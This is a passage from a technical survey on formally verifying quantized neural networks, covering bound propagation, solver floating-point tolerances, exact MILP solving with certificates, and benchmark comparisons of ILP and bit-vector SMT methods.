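- If the range stays within the limits, only rounding matters. The strip is y = x ± 0.5, unless the sum always rounds to the same integer, in which case the output is again constant.
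- If the range crosses the lower limit, the upper limit or both, the strip has a slope below 1. The paper gives a formula for each of these three cases and proves that no strip around the staircase is narrower.

The second hidden neuron stays within the clipping limits, so its output is its sum plus 0.5ε₃. The first can be clipped at 0, and its largest output is 8. The formula gives a slope of 8/(8 + 4.125 − 0.5) = 0.688, and the strip runs from 0.688x − 0.344 to 0.688x + 2.839, a height of 3.18. Separate steps for rounding and ReLU would give a strip 3.62 high and add two new symbols. The combined step gives tighter bounds and adds fewer symbols, all of which carry over to every later layer.

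The strip still allows impossible outputs for the first neuron, from −3.18 to 8.26, although the staircase stays between 0 and 8. Constrained zonotopes remove these values by adding linear inequalities on the noise symbols, here y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 8. Adding up coefficients then no longer gives the output range, so computing each end of each range requires solving a linear program.

Debbas and colleagues compared both kinds with QEBVerif's linear bounds on ten ACAS Xu networks, a common set of test networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They used 6, 8 and 10 bits and five radii around a single input point, which gave 150 runs. The table shows the average width of the error interval and the average time:

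| Radius | Width: QEBVerif's linear bounds | Width: constrained zonotopes | Width: plain zonotopes | Time: QEBVerif's linear bounds | Time: constrained zonotopes | Time: plain zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 422 ms | 94 ms | 1 ms |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 485 ms | 170 ms | 1 ms |
| 13 | 74 | 112 | 175 | 611 ms | 413 ms | 3 ms |
| 19 | 194 | 327 | 512 | 641 ms | 541 ms | 1 ms |
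| 26 | 435 | 706 | 1,108 | 660 ms | 691 ms | 3 ms |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave intervals about 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65% to 80% less time. From radius 13 on, QEBVerif's intervals were narrower. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times as fast as QEBVerif on average. Part of this speed difference may be due to the programming language, since QEBVerif runs in Python and the zonotope code in Julia.

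The advantage of constrained zonotopes at small radii comes mostly from low-precision formats. At radius 6 and 6 bits, constrained zonotopes gave a width of 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 10 bits, QEBVerif gave a slightly smaller width, 2.8 compared with 3.7. This fits the earlier results, in which QEBVerif's linear bounds did worst on coarse formats.

Debbas and colleagues propagate the two networks separately and subtract at the end, an approach QEBVerif was designed to avoid. Giving both networks the same noise symbols for the input hardly changed the average width (361.2 instead of 361.1). Their step for rounding and clipping apparently makes up for the separate propagation at small radii but not at large ones.

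Narrower intervals do not always lead to more proofs. QEBVerif's own tests on ACAS Xu networks allow an error of at most 0.4 in either direction, so a proof requires an interval no wider than 0.8. The narrowest average in the table is 1.4. Some individual runs will have produced narrow enough intervals, but the study reports widths, not the number of proofs. At radius 13 and above, all the averages are far wider than 0.8.

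A fuller version of the constrained method uses up to four inequalities per neuron, instead of two, to describe the convex hull of the staircase exactly. Its intervals were less than 0.6% narrower than the simpler version's, and the simpler version was 35% to 46% faster. Single-neuron hulls helped just as little in the integer programs of the previous section.

### Splitting the region instead of calling a solver

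When the bounds don't decide whether a property holds, a verifier can use an ILP solver or split the input region into pieces and bound each one separately. Smaller pieces have narrower ranges, so the bounds get tighter.

If the method only compares the two output ranges, it has to split the earlier region of six inputs, with x₁ from 9 to 11 and x₂ from 1 to 2, because the ranges for the whole region overlap. It first splits by x₂. For the three inputs with x₂ = 1, the ranges are 6 to 8 and 10 to 12, so that half is safe. For x₂ = 2, the ranges are 7 to 10 and 9 to 12, which overlap, so the method keeps splitting until it reaches the single inputs (9, 2), (10, 2) and (11, 2), all of which get class 2.

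On a quantized network, this procedure always finishes with the right answer, because the region contains finitely many integer inputs and the intervals for a single input shrink to the network's actual values. But splitting can save little work, as in the example, where it took four pieces to settle six inputs. With 784 pixels, splitting helps only if most pieces are settled long before they shrink to single images.

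In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues presented a complete check built on interval propagation that runs entirely on a GPU, in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. They described it as the first for quantized networks, since all earlier verifiers relied on constraint solvers, which do not run on GPUs. Interval propagation suits GPUs well because each layer takes two matrix multiplications, followed by rounding and clipping at both ends of each interval. The first multiplication applies the weights w to the centres of the input intervals, and the second applies the absolute values |w| to their radii. For the first hidden neuron at radius 4, the weighted sum has centre (9·10 − 20·3)/16 = 1.875 and radius (9·4 + 20·3)/16 = 6.

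Lechner and colleagues also train networks so that intervals work well on them. Ordinary training rewards a high score for the correct class on each image, while interval training rewards a high lower bound for the correct class and low upper bounds for the others over a region around the image. Rounding again blocks the gradient, so, much as in EQV, the training software rounds when it computes the bounds but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

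They report that this approach certified more robustness than earlier methods, but that low precision makes interval training difficult. The approach doesn't help someone who must verify a finished network and can't retrain it.

The leading method for real-valued networks now combines GPU bounds with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first. This verifier propagates linear bounds on a GPU and splits either the input region or the cases of individual neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that, when splitting the input, the verifier picks the dimension expected to give the greatest improvement and bounds many pieces at once.

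*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that would carry over to quantized networks. It shrinks the input region using the condition that a split adds, then updates the bounds of the other neurons. The paper calls this "clipping", but it is unrelated to saturation. In the example network at radius 4, suppose a split requires the first hidden neuron to output at least 4. Then 9x₁ − 20x₂ must be at least 56, which forces x₁ to be at least 6.2 and x₂ to be at most 3.5. Since both are integers, the region shrinks to x₁ from 7 to 14 and x₂ from 0 to 3. The second hidden neuron's range narrows from 9–27 to 11–24, even though the split was on the first neuron.

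Such updates are fast on a GPU. For a network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues report that they take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all bounds again. They also compared a more precise version with Gurobi. Even when stopped after ten iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while their method took 0.0028 seconds and was about as accurate. On some benchmarks, the additions reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

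None of this work reports results on networks with integer arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues' examples of functions that α,β-CROWN supports include ReLU, sigmoid and max pooling, but not rounding. EQV's half-unit bounds and its two ReLUs would give such a verifier sound bounds for a quantized network, but the verifier would not be complete if it split only on the cases of each ReLU. Fixing whether an ordinary ReLU neuron is on or off makes it exactly linear, but a quantized neuron still has a step for every output value. The half unit of slack therefore remains until the search also splits on output values, as an ILP solver does, or on the inputs.

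## Whether a floating-point solver's answer can be trusted

The encodings are mathematically exact, but Gurobi and nearly all other solvers use 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results, so the solvers have to tolerate small constraint violations. As a result, a solver can return a counterexample that fails when run on the actual network or, much worse, wrongly certify an unsafe network as safe.

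### What the solver accepts as a solution

By default, Gurobi counts a constraint as satisfied if the solution violates it by at most 10^−6, and a variable as an integer if it lies within 10^−5 of one (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*). Users can tighten both tolerances, but only to 10^−9 (*FeasibilityTol*, *IntFeasTol*). Very tight integrality tolerances can slow the solver considerably.

Both tolerances are absolute, so their effect depends on the size of the coefficients. An error of 10^−5 in a variable changes its term by only 0.00009 if the coefficient is 9, but by 10 if the coefficient is a million. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* warns that violations can exceed the tolerances in ill-conditioned models, where tiny numerical errors have large effects.

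Tolerances can make an infeasible model appear feasible. No x satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10^−10, but x = 0 satisfies both within tolerance. Gurobi doesn't search for such solutions, but may return one if it happens to find one. It can therefore report the same model as feasible in one run and infeasible in another. This can happen, for example, when presolve, the simplification step before the search, fixes a variable and so leaves it no tolerance.

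### A binary variable that is almost 0

Big-M constraints multiply a binary variable by a large constant, which also multiplies any error in the variable's value. With M = 1,000,000, a binary variable at 0.00001 still counts as 0, but it contributes 10 to its constraint.

In the big-M form of z = max(x, 0), for example, the constraints x − z ≤ M·b and x − z ≥ −M·b force z to equal x when b = 0. If b is 0.00001 instead and M is 1,000,000, z can be anything from 2 to 22 when x is 12.

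This is enough to produce a false counterexample in the example network. Take the compact encoding in which a binary a marks clipping at the bottom:

s − 16y ≥ −8 − M·a

On the input (10, 2), the second hidden neuron has the integer sum s = 274 and should output 17. The output 18 gives 274 − 288 = −14, which violates the constraint when a = 0. But with M = 1,000,000 and a = 0.00001, the right side is −18, so the solver can accept 18. The first output neuron then has the sum −12·3 + 10·18 = 144, which should give 9, but the same error allows 10. The second output neuron correctly gives 10. The scores are tied at 10 and the tie goes to class 1, so the solver can report (10, 2) as a counterexample to its own classification. The real network outputs (8, 10) and predicts class 2.

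An *M* of 1,568 is large enough for every neuron in this network. With that value, the same error in *a* shifts the limit by 0.016, which is far too little to admit a wrong integer.

### A rounding margin below the tolerance

The second failure needs no big-M constraint. With the offset that Mistry and colleagues recommend for B-bit numbers, a value that is one too low may violate its rounding constraint by only 2^(−2B). The table compares this margin with Gurobi's feasibility tolerance:

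| Bits | Margin | Above the default, 10^−6? | Above the minimum, 10^−9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5·10^−5 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 9.5·10^−7 | no | yes |
| 12 | 6.0·10^−8 | no | yes |
| 14 | 3.7·10^−9 | no | yes |
| 16 | 2.3·10^−10 | no | no |

The solver's default tolerance is already slightly too loose to exclude the wrong value at 10 bits, and at 16 bits no permitted tolerance is tight enough. Storing the offset causes no error, because 64-bit numbers represent even 1 − 2^−32 exactly. Mistry and colleagues ran scaling tests on types of up to 16 bits, so any counterexample reported at 16 bits needs checking.

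Even at 8 bits, the margin is safe only if the neuron's inputs are close enough to integers. The default integrality tolerance allows a single input to be off by 10^−5. Multiplied by a weight of 127 and divided by 16, that error changes the quotient by 8·10^−5, which is five times the margin. Mistry and colleagues avoid this by setting the integrality tolerance to 10^−9. The errors of 784 inputs with that weight then change the quotient by at most about 6·10^−6 in total.

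### False counterexamples and false proofs

Both failures add false input-output pairs to the encoding, so the solver can return false counterexamples. These are easy to catch by rounding the solver's input values to the nearest integers, confirming that they lie in the region, and running the network on them in integer arithmetic, ideally with the code that runs on the device. If the property fails in this run, the counterexample is genuine, no matter how the solver found it.

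If the property holds for the input that the solver returns as a counterexample, it may still fail elsewhere in the region. Mistry and colleagues configure Gurobi to stop at the first solution, so a false counterexample leaves the rest of the region unsearched. The user has to tighten the tolerances or reduce the big-M constant, then run the solver again.

If the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to run through the network to check the result. Tolerances don't cause this error directly, because a real counterexample satisfies the integer constraints exactly, and so also within tolerance. The solver can miss it only if a step before or during the search wrongly removes it. Apart from a badly chosen ε or M, this can happen in two ways.

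Floating-point error can make a neuron's computed range slightly too narrow. Suppose a neuron's sum can reach exactly 8.5, which rounds to 9, but floating-point bound propagation gives an upper bound of 8.4999999. This bound rounds to 8, so the encoding excludes the output 9 and every counterexample that depends on it. Computing the intervals in integers avoids the error. Linear bounds with fractional coefficients need a small outward correction before rounding.

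The second is an error in the solver's calculations. To discard a branch, the solver looks for multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −3. Rounding errors of 10^−10 can't affect that conclusion, but they could make 0 ≤ 0 look like a contradiction. Large coefficients make this more likely, because the calculation then subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. Cutting planes (extra inequalities derived to tighten the relaxation) and presolve carry the same risk.

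Gurobi demonstrates such a wrong answer on a linear program with 2,172 variables by randomly changing the variables' units, which leaves the problem mathematically the same. When the units change by factors of up to 1,000, the solver still finds the correct optimum. With factors of up to 10^7, it warns that its solution violates a constraint by 839,220. With factors of up to 10^8, it stops almost at once and reports that the model is "infeasible or unbounded". In a verification task, a user could easily mistake such a result for a proof. The coefficients in that run range from 3·10^−13 to 10^15, while Gurobi recommends a range of at most six orders of magnitude.

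### Attacks on verifiers of real-valued networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately provoked false proofs for real-valued networks from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just verify the network as robust on it, then used MIPVerify to find the permitted image closest to a misclassification. They randomly changed that image's pixels by about 10^−7 until rounding errors in the network caused a misclassification. They tried this on 64 images with each of five implementations of the network's convolutions and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

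The last step of Jia and Rinard's attack has no counterpart in an integer network, because pixels change only in whole steps and integer sums have no rounding error to exploit. They suggest quantization as a remedy. The attack could matter again if the deployed code differs from the encoded arithmetic, as it does when PyTorch rescales sums in floating point.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network whose floating-point output depends on the order of additions. It computes ω − ω + 1 for a huge weight ω, which should give 1. But 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every integer above 2^53, so ω + 1 can round to ω, and adding in the order ω + 1 − ω then gives 0. They tested 500 variants with weights from 2^54 to 2^70, using MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. All three solvers reported that none of the variants had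 an adversarial input, although every variant did.

Weights as large as 2^54 are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 layers, which brings a typical weight down to about 6.5 or 2.1. The attack still worked in over 92% of cases when the original weight was 2^54, and in all cases when it was larger. They also used the construction to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered by a single bright pixel in the corner. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this particular attack.

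An 8-bit network can't contain this construction. Its weights are at most 128 in absolute value, and clipping stops values from growing across layers. A sum over 784 inputs stays below about 51 million, whereas 2^53 is about 9·10^15. Only M could be that large, since Zhang and colleagues leave its size to the person writing the encoding. With M = 10^17, adding 1 to M would have no effect in floating point, just as in the attack. A small M avoids this problem, but it doesn't prove that all the solver's internal calculations are accurate.

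Recent work on floating-point networks has found more such problems. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of most leading verifiers and their floating-point implementations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that guarantees derived in real arithmetic can fail when the network runs in floating point, most clearly with 16-bit numbers. Only the first problem can affect a network that uses only integers, because it comes from the verifier's arithmetic rather than the network's.

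Tools that analyse program code can also give wrong answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, and six of them gave at least one wrong verdict. Most of these errors were false alarms. Only one tool, PeSCo, declared unsafe programs safe, in 10 to 27 tasks depending on how the test modelled the mathematical library functions.

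### Keeping the numbers small

The cheapest remedy is to write the constraints with integer coefficients, as in the form without ε, and to take M from computed bounds. One can then check in advance whether tolerances could admit a false solution. Take a constraint in which all coefficients and variables are integers, and let C be the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, including M. If

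integrality tolerance · C + feasibility tolerance < 1

then rounding the solver's values to the nearest integers gives an exact solution. Rounding shifts the left side by at most the first term, and the solver allowed a violation of at most the second. After rounding, the left side is an integer that exceeds its limit by less than 1, so it doesn't exceed the limit at all.

For the second hidden neuron of the example network with M = 1,568, C is 24 + 17 + 16 + 1,568 = 1,625, and the left side of the condition is about 0.016 at the default tolerances. With M = 1,000,000, the left side is about 10, so the condition fails. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit weights can fail the condition at the default tolerances even without the M term. With an integrality tolerance of 10^−9, the same neuron passes even if M is 51 million. The guarantee assumes that the solver stays within its tolerances, and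 it rules out only false counterexamples.

When M can't be made smaller, Gurobi's documentation suggests indicator constraints, which may give more accurate solutions but often take longer.

Integer coefficients don't help if they are enormous. TensorFlow Lite stores the multiplier 0.003 of the earlier example neuron as 1,649,267,442/2^39. For its version with a single rounding, an exact constraint on the integer sum s and the rounded result r is

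0 ≤ 1,649,267,442·s + 2^38 − 2^39·r ≤ 2^39 − 1

For s = −500, the device computes r = −2. The wrong value r = −1 makes the middle expression −168, which is clearly outside the limits. But an error of 10^−9 in r changes the expression by about 550, so the solver can accept the wrong value even at its tightest setting.

### Solving in exact arithmetic

An exact solver avoids this problem. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a new mode of the open-source solver SCIP that solves MILPs without tolerances. It reads and stores all coefficients as exact fractions. To save time, it still does much of the work in floating point, but it rounds each result in the safe direction, so an error can weaken a bound but never make it wrong. Where this isn't enough, it solves the linear relaxation exactly.

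Hojny and colleagues measured the cost on a standard collection of MILPs, with three random seeds per problem and a two-hour limit. The table covers the 350 runs that at least one setting solved:

| SCIP setting | Runs solved | Average time on the 153 runs that all settings solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating point, same features as exact | 235 | 223 s |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 s |

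The exact mode took 6.8 times as long as default SCIP on the runs that all settings solved, and 10.8 times as long over all 350 runs. Much of the difference comes from features that the exact mode doesn't yet support. When both used the same features, the exact mode took 3.6 and 2.6 times as long, respectively.

These factors come from comparing SCIP with itself, but the published encodings were tested with Gurobi. In a preliminary test by Mistry and colleagues on 500 collision avoidance properties, Gurobi needed 46 seconds of solving time. The open-source solver CBC needed 1,593 seconds and left five unsolved, and GLPK timed out on 191. They did not test SCIP, so the total slowdown from switching from Gurobi to an exact solver is unknown.

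The exact mode accepts only linear constraints, so perturbations measured by the Euclidean norm would need the linear version of the constraint instead of the quadratic one, and a choice between two cases would need big-M constraints. A large M does not affect correctness in this mode.

### Proofs that another program can check

Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against programming errors, and SCIP is too complex for anyone to verify its code formally. But it can write a certificate, a file that records each step of its reasoning for a separate program to check. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) points out that checking a solution is easy, but without a certificate, checking that no better one exists means examining many nodes of the search. Likewise, in verification, a counterexample is easy to check, but a proof that none exists is hard to check without a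 certificate.

SCIP writes its certificates in a format called VIPR, which permits only simple steps. A step may multiply known inequalities by suitable numbers and add them. It may round an inequality's limit to an integer if all the variables and coefficients in that inequality are integers. It may also split the problem into two cases and combine the results.

The first two kinds of step are enough to prove the example network safe for x₁ from 9 to 11 and x₂ from 1 to 2. No neuron clips in this region, so each satisfies −8 ≤ s − 16y ≤ 7. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden values and y₁ and y₂ the outputs. A counterexample would need y₁ ≥ y₂.

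1. The first hidden neuron gives 16h₁ ≥ 9x₁ − 20x₂ − 7 ≥ 81 − 40 − 7 = 34. So h₁ ≥ 2.125, and rounding gives h₁ ≥ 3.
2. The second gives 16h₂ ≤ 24x₁ + 17x₂ + 8 ≤ 264 + 34 + 8 = 306. So h₂ ≤ 19.125, and rounding gives h₂ ≤ 19.
3. The output neurons together give 16(y₁ − y₂) ≤ −25h₁ + 3h₂ + 15 ≤ −75 + 57 + 15 = −3.
4. Since y₁ ≥ y₂ would make the left side at least 0, this implies 0 ≤ −3, a contradiction.

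A checker only has to repeat this arithmetic. Without the rounding in the first two steps, the limit in the third would be 19.25 and there would be no contradiction.

Certificates for larger problems are much longer but still practical. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016), which introduced VIPR, found that checking took significantly less time than solving. On 49 benchmark problems, *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) measured an average total overhead of 57.7% for writing, completing and checking the certificates.

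The checker can itself contain mistakes. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) presents two forged certificates that the standard checker mishandles. The checker accepts the first as valid. The second is for a problem with no solution and lists none, yet the checker prints that it has successfully checked the solution. Hojny and colleagues mention a more rigorous checker, which its developers proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4.

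SCIP's certificates also start only after presolve. A separate method can certify presolve, but only for problems in which all variables are binary and all data are integers. An encoding with integer coefficients could meet this condition by representing each 8-bit integer as eight binary variables. Turning presolve off would be simpler, but solving would probably take longer.

A certificate proves that a list of constraints has no solution, but not that the constraints describe the network correctly. An encoding with too small an M or a wrong tie rule could therefore yield a valid certificate for an unsafe network. Running the network on many inputs and checking that the resulting values satisfy every constraint exactly can catch some of these errors.

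Nobody appears to have applied exact MILP solving or VIPR certificates to quantized networks yet. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that exact solvers had not been used for neural network verification, and named three obstacles: solving might be too slow, the translation of a network into constraints would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to an exact implementation. Integer networks largely avoid the last two because their weights are integers and their sums are exact.

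Speed remains the main obstacle. On the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, EQV's plain ILP would average only about 36 seconds per image at radius 4 even if it took 11 times as long. At radius 16, however, most images already timed out in floating point.

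## Speed and exactness compared with bit-vector SMT

SCIP's exact mode removes floating-point tolerances but is slower. Bit-vector SMT has no such tolerances because it treats a network's arithmetic as operations on machine words. Giacobbe and colleagues introduced this approach for multi-bit networks, and the integer linear encodings of 2022 were designed to be faster. They were faster on image classifiers, often by a factor of several hundred, but SMT left fewer cases unresolved on a set of deep networks with only five inputs.

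### A layer in machine words

A bit-vector is a word of fixed length, and a bit-vector solver knows the operations that a processor performs on such words, including addition, multiplication, shifts, comparisons and bitwise logic. A quantized layer therefore translates almost line by line. For the first hidden neuron of the example network, the translation is

s = 9·x₁ − 20·x₂

r = (s + 8) >> 4

y = 0 if r < 0, otherwise 63 if r > 63, otherwise r

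The symbol >> shifts a word to the right and keeps its sign, which rounds the result down. Adding 8, half of 16, before the shift rounds to the nearest integer instead, with halves rounded up. On the input (10, 2), s is 50 and s + 8 is 58, or 111010 in binary. Dropping the last four digits leaves binary 11, which is 3. The last line is an if-then-else expression that clips the result. The translation needs neither ε nor M.

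The solver then turns the words into Boolean logic, a step called bit-blasting. Every bit becomes a Boolean variable and every operation becomes a circuit. An addition, for example, becomes a row of one-bit adders, each passing its carry to the next. A SAT solver then searches for values that satisfy all the circuits. It sets a bit and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that excludes the choices responsible.

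Bit-vector SMT needs large circuits to compute a neuron's weighted sum. For k-bit weights and values and n inputs, Giacobbe and colleagues reserve 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits for the sum, or 23 bits for 6-bit numbers and 784 inputs. Adding 784 products of 12 bits each takes 783 additions, which require more than 9,000 one-bit adders for a single neuron, and the multiplications need further circuits. An integer linear encoding writes the same sum as one linear expression.

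Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the formulas smaller. They first compute an interval for each neuron, as QVIP later did, and then simplify in three ways:

- They remove branches of the if-then-else that the interval rules out. At radius 4 around (10, 2), r lies between −4 and 8 in the example neuron, so the comparison with 63 disappears.
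- They give each word only as many bits as its interval requires. In the same region, s lies between −66 and 126, which fits in 8 bits instead of the standard 14.
- They reuse multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, it can obtain 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left.

They tested these techniques on 391 images of handwritten digits, switching off one part at a time:

| Version | Images solved | Total time on solved images |
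|---|---|---|
| Everything switched on | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| No reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| No shortened words | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |
| No removal of branches | 88 | 83.2 hours |

Nearly all of the gain came from intervals and the branches they eliminate. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two techniques help so little because of their solver, Boolector. Boolector runs a quick local search before bit-blasting, and extra dependencies in the rewritten formulas may hinder this search.

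Related work gives the solver fixed-point numbers directly. In *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2020), Baranowski and colleagues formally defined this arithmetic and translated it to bit-vectors and to real numbers. According to Mistry and colleagues, the bit-vector translation performed better.

### What each method can state exactly

Boolean logic has no tolerances, so a bit cannot weaken a constraint by being almost 0, and no rounding margin is too small for the solver to enforce. This matters most for arithmetic with large constants. A floating-point solver could not handle TensorFlow Lite's stored multiplier of 1,649,267,442 even at its tightest setting, but a bit-vector encoding handles it exactly with a multiplication and a shift, although the resulting circuit is large.

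Bit-vectors need no extra encoding for wraparound overflow, because fixed-length words wrap automatically. An ILP needs an additional integer variable to model it, and the resulting relaxation is weak.

Some properties concern individual bits. Suppose a controller reads the fourth bit from the right of an output as an alarm flag, and one wants to prove that the flag is always on. In bit-vectors this takes a single test. An ILP has to split the output into its bits first:

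y = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅

The property is then b₃ = 1, which holds for the example network's outputs 8 and 10. Logical operations on bits can also be written as linear constraints. For instance, c is the AND of a and b if c ≤ a, c ≤ b and c ≥ a + b − 1. An ILP can therefore express any bit-level property, but each output needs as many extra binary variables as it has bits, and the relaxation constrains them only weakly.

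Bit-vectors can express any linear constraint on bounded integers if the words are long enough, but they cannot represent the unrounded real values that QEBVerif needs to compare a quantized network with its original. For a quantized network alone, bit-vectors can express everything that an ILP can, so the reason to use ILP is speed.

Complexity theory does not settle whether integer linear programming or bit-vector SMT should be faster. Henzinger and colleagues proved that checking bit-vector properties of quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and so widely believed to be harder than NP-complete problems, which they thought partly explained why SMT tools scale poorly. But their proof uses words that are exponentially long compared with the problem description. Alsmann and colleagues show that checking linear and bit-vector properties is NP-complete in both cases once the network is stored at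 its final precision, such as 8 bits. When the network is given in full precision and the word length is written in binary, checking bit-vector properties is PSPACE-hard, while checking linear properties is still NP-complete.

### QVIP against the SMT encoding

Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP and Henzinger and colleagues' bit-vector SMT tool on four 6-bit image classifiers, three for handwritten digits and one for clothing, with a limit of two hours per image. The table shows the share of images each tool settled using one thread. The last column shows the SMT tool's time divided by QVIP's on the images the SMT tool settled.

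| Hidden neurons | Radius | Images | SMT | QVIP | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, digits | 1 | 99 | 100% | 100% | 24 |
| 64, digits | 2 | 99 | 94% | 100% | 2,190 |
| 64, digits | 3 | 96 | 73% | 100% | 410 |
| 64, digits | 4 | 97 | 55% | 100% | 450 |
| 100, digits | 1 | 98 | 84% | 100% | 57 |
| 100, digits | 2 | 100 | 22% | 97% | 1,040 |
| 100, digits | 3 | 96 | 4% | 95% | 1,670 |
| 100, digits | 4 | 99 | 0% | 81% | – |
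| 64 and 32, digits | 1 | 50 | 42% | 98% | 1,770 |
| 64 and 32, digits | 2 | 49 | 6% | 86% | 97 |
| 64 and 32, digits | 3 | 48 | 0% | 44% | – |
| 64 and 32, digits | 4 | 49 | 0% | 20% | – |
| 64, clothing | 1 | 87 | 87% | 100% | 150 |
| 64, clothing | 2 | 90 | 81% | 100% | 200 |
| 64, clothing | 3 | 43 | 60% | 100% | 3,890 |
| 64, clothing | 4 | 44 | 41% | 98% | 320 |

Of the 1,244 images, QVIP settled 1,142 and SMT settled 640. The median speedup in the table is about 410. The speedups in individual rows are less reliable because some are based on very few images, such as the speedup of 1,670, which is based on only four.

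The speedups exclude images on which SMT timed out, but QVIP's advantage was no smaller on those images. On the first network at radius 4, SMT spent at least 88 hours on 44 images that timed out. QVIP settled all 44 in 769 seconds, which is at least 410 times as fast.

QVIP can also use several threads, which the SMT tool cannot do. With 28 threads, it was faster on hard images but slower on easy ones. For the clothing classifier at radius 1, the 76 images that SMT had solved took QVIP 0.80 seconds on one thread and 1.29 seconds on 28. The other 11 took 993 seconds on one thread and 48 seconds on 28. Neither tool could solve one clothing image at radius 4, even with 24 hours.

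Zhang and colleagues took the smallest digit network from Henzinger and colleagues, but they list one hidden layer of 64 neurons, whereas Henzinger and colleagues describe two, of 64 and 32. The SMT tool solved almost the same number of images in both papers (315 and 318 of 391), so the network was probably the same and one description is wrong. SMT did far worse on a network with layers of 64 and 32 that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, which suggests that the borrowed network has only one hidden layer. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the tools, since both ran on the same file.

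### The comparisons by Mistry and colleagues

Mistry and colleagues compared their MILP encoding with both SMT approaches. In their most quoted result, on the digit and clothing classifiers of Henzinger and colleagues, MILP settled all 800 images within the 180-second limit, and they report that SMT timed out on 288.

The figure of 288 SMT timeouts is probably too high. It equals 800 minus the 512 images that Henzinger and colleagues solved, so it seems to count every other image as a timeout. But they attempted only about 655 images, because they used fewer clothing images at the larger radii and, judging by their percentages, left out misclassified ones. That leaves about 143 real failures, so SMT's failure rate was closer to 22% than 36%, which is still worse than the MILP's.

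The MILP's reported speedups, 15 times for digits and 8.5 times for clothing, may come entirely from the images on which SMT was slow. Henzinger and colleagues report average SMT times of 90 and 49 seconds on solved images, but medians of only 5 and 4 seconds. If the speedups refer to these averages, the MILP took about 6 seconds per image on average. Its median would be similar, since Mistry and colleagues report that the mean and median of their times hardly differ, so SMT would have been about as fast on a typical solved image. Much of the MILP's time may have gone into building the constraints. In the preliminary test on 500 collision avoidance properties, this step took about 1,033 seconds in total, while Gurobi solved most of the properties in a fraction of a second each.

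The remaining tests use the bit-vector translation of Baranowski and colleagues, without the improvements by Henzinger and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Tasks | MILP timeouts, one thread | MILP timeouts, eight threads | SMT failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digit classifiers | 315 | 25 | 0 | 315 |
| TwinStream | 81 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The digit classifiers had up to two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the time limit was one minute for the smallest and one hour for the others. SMT timed out on three of them and ran out of memory on the fourth. TwinStream consists of artificial networks that subtract the outputs of two identical halves and add a positive constant, so the result is always positive. On TwinStream, the MILP was only 2.3 times as fast as SMT on one thread and 2.5 times as fast on eight. On the collision avoidance benchmark, which has 500 properties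 of a single small network, it was 10 times as fast on one thread and 15 times as fast on eight.

The 45 ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs and six hidden layers each, are the exception. On tasks that finished, the MILP was 2.5 times as fast as SMT on one thread and 13 times as fast on eight. But it left 40 tasks unsolved on one thread, eight times as many as SMT, and 20 on eight threads. The average speeds exclude unfinished tasks, which favors the method that finishes fewer.

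### Why ILP is usually faster, and why not on ACAS Xu

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for QVIP's speed. The first is that the SMT formulas represent numbers in binary and contain many if-then-else expressions, both of which slow the solver, while QVIP uses integer variables and replaces each if-then-else with binary variables. The second is that Gurobi's methods may suit this kind of problem better.

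The experiment with switched-off techniques supports part of this, since removing unnecessary branches more than tripled the number of solved images. But the number of choices can't explain QVIP's advantage, because QVIP has more cases to consider. Its encoding has up to 64 possible output values for a 6-bit neuron, while the SMT encoding has three cases for clipping a value.

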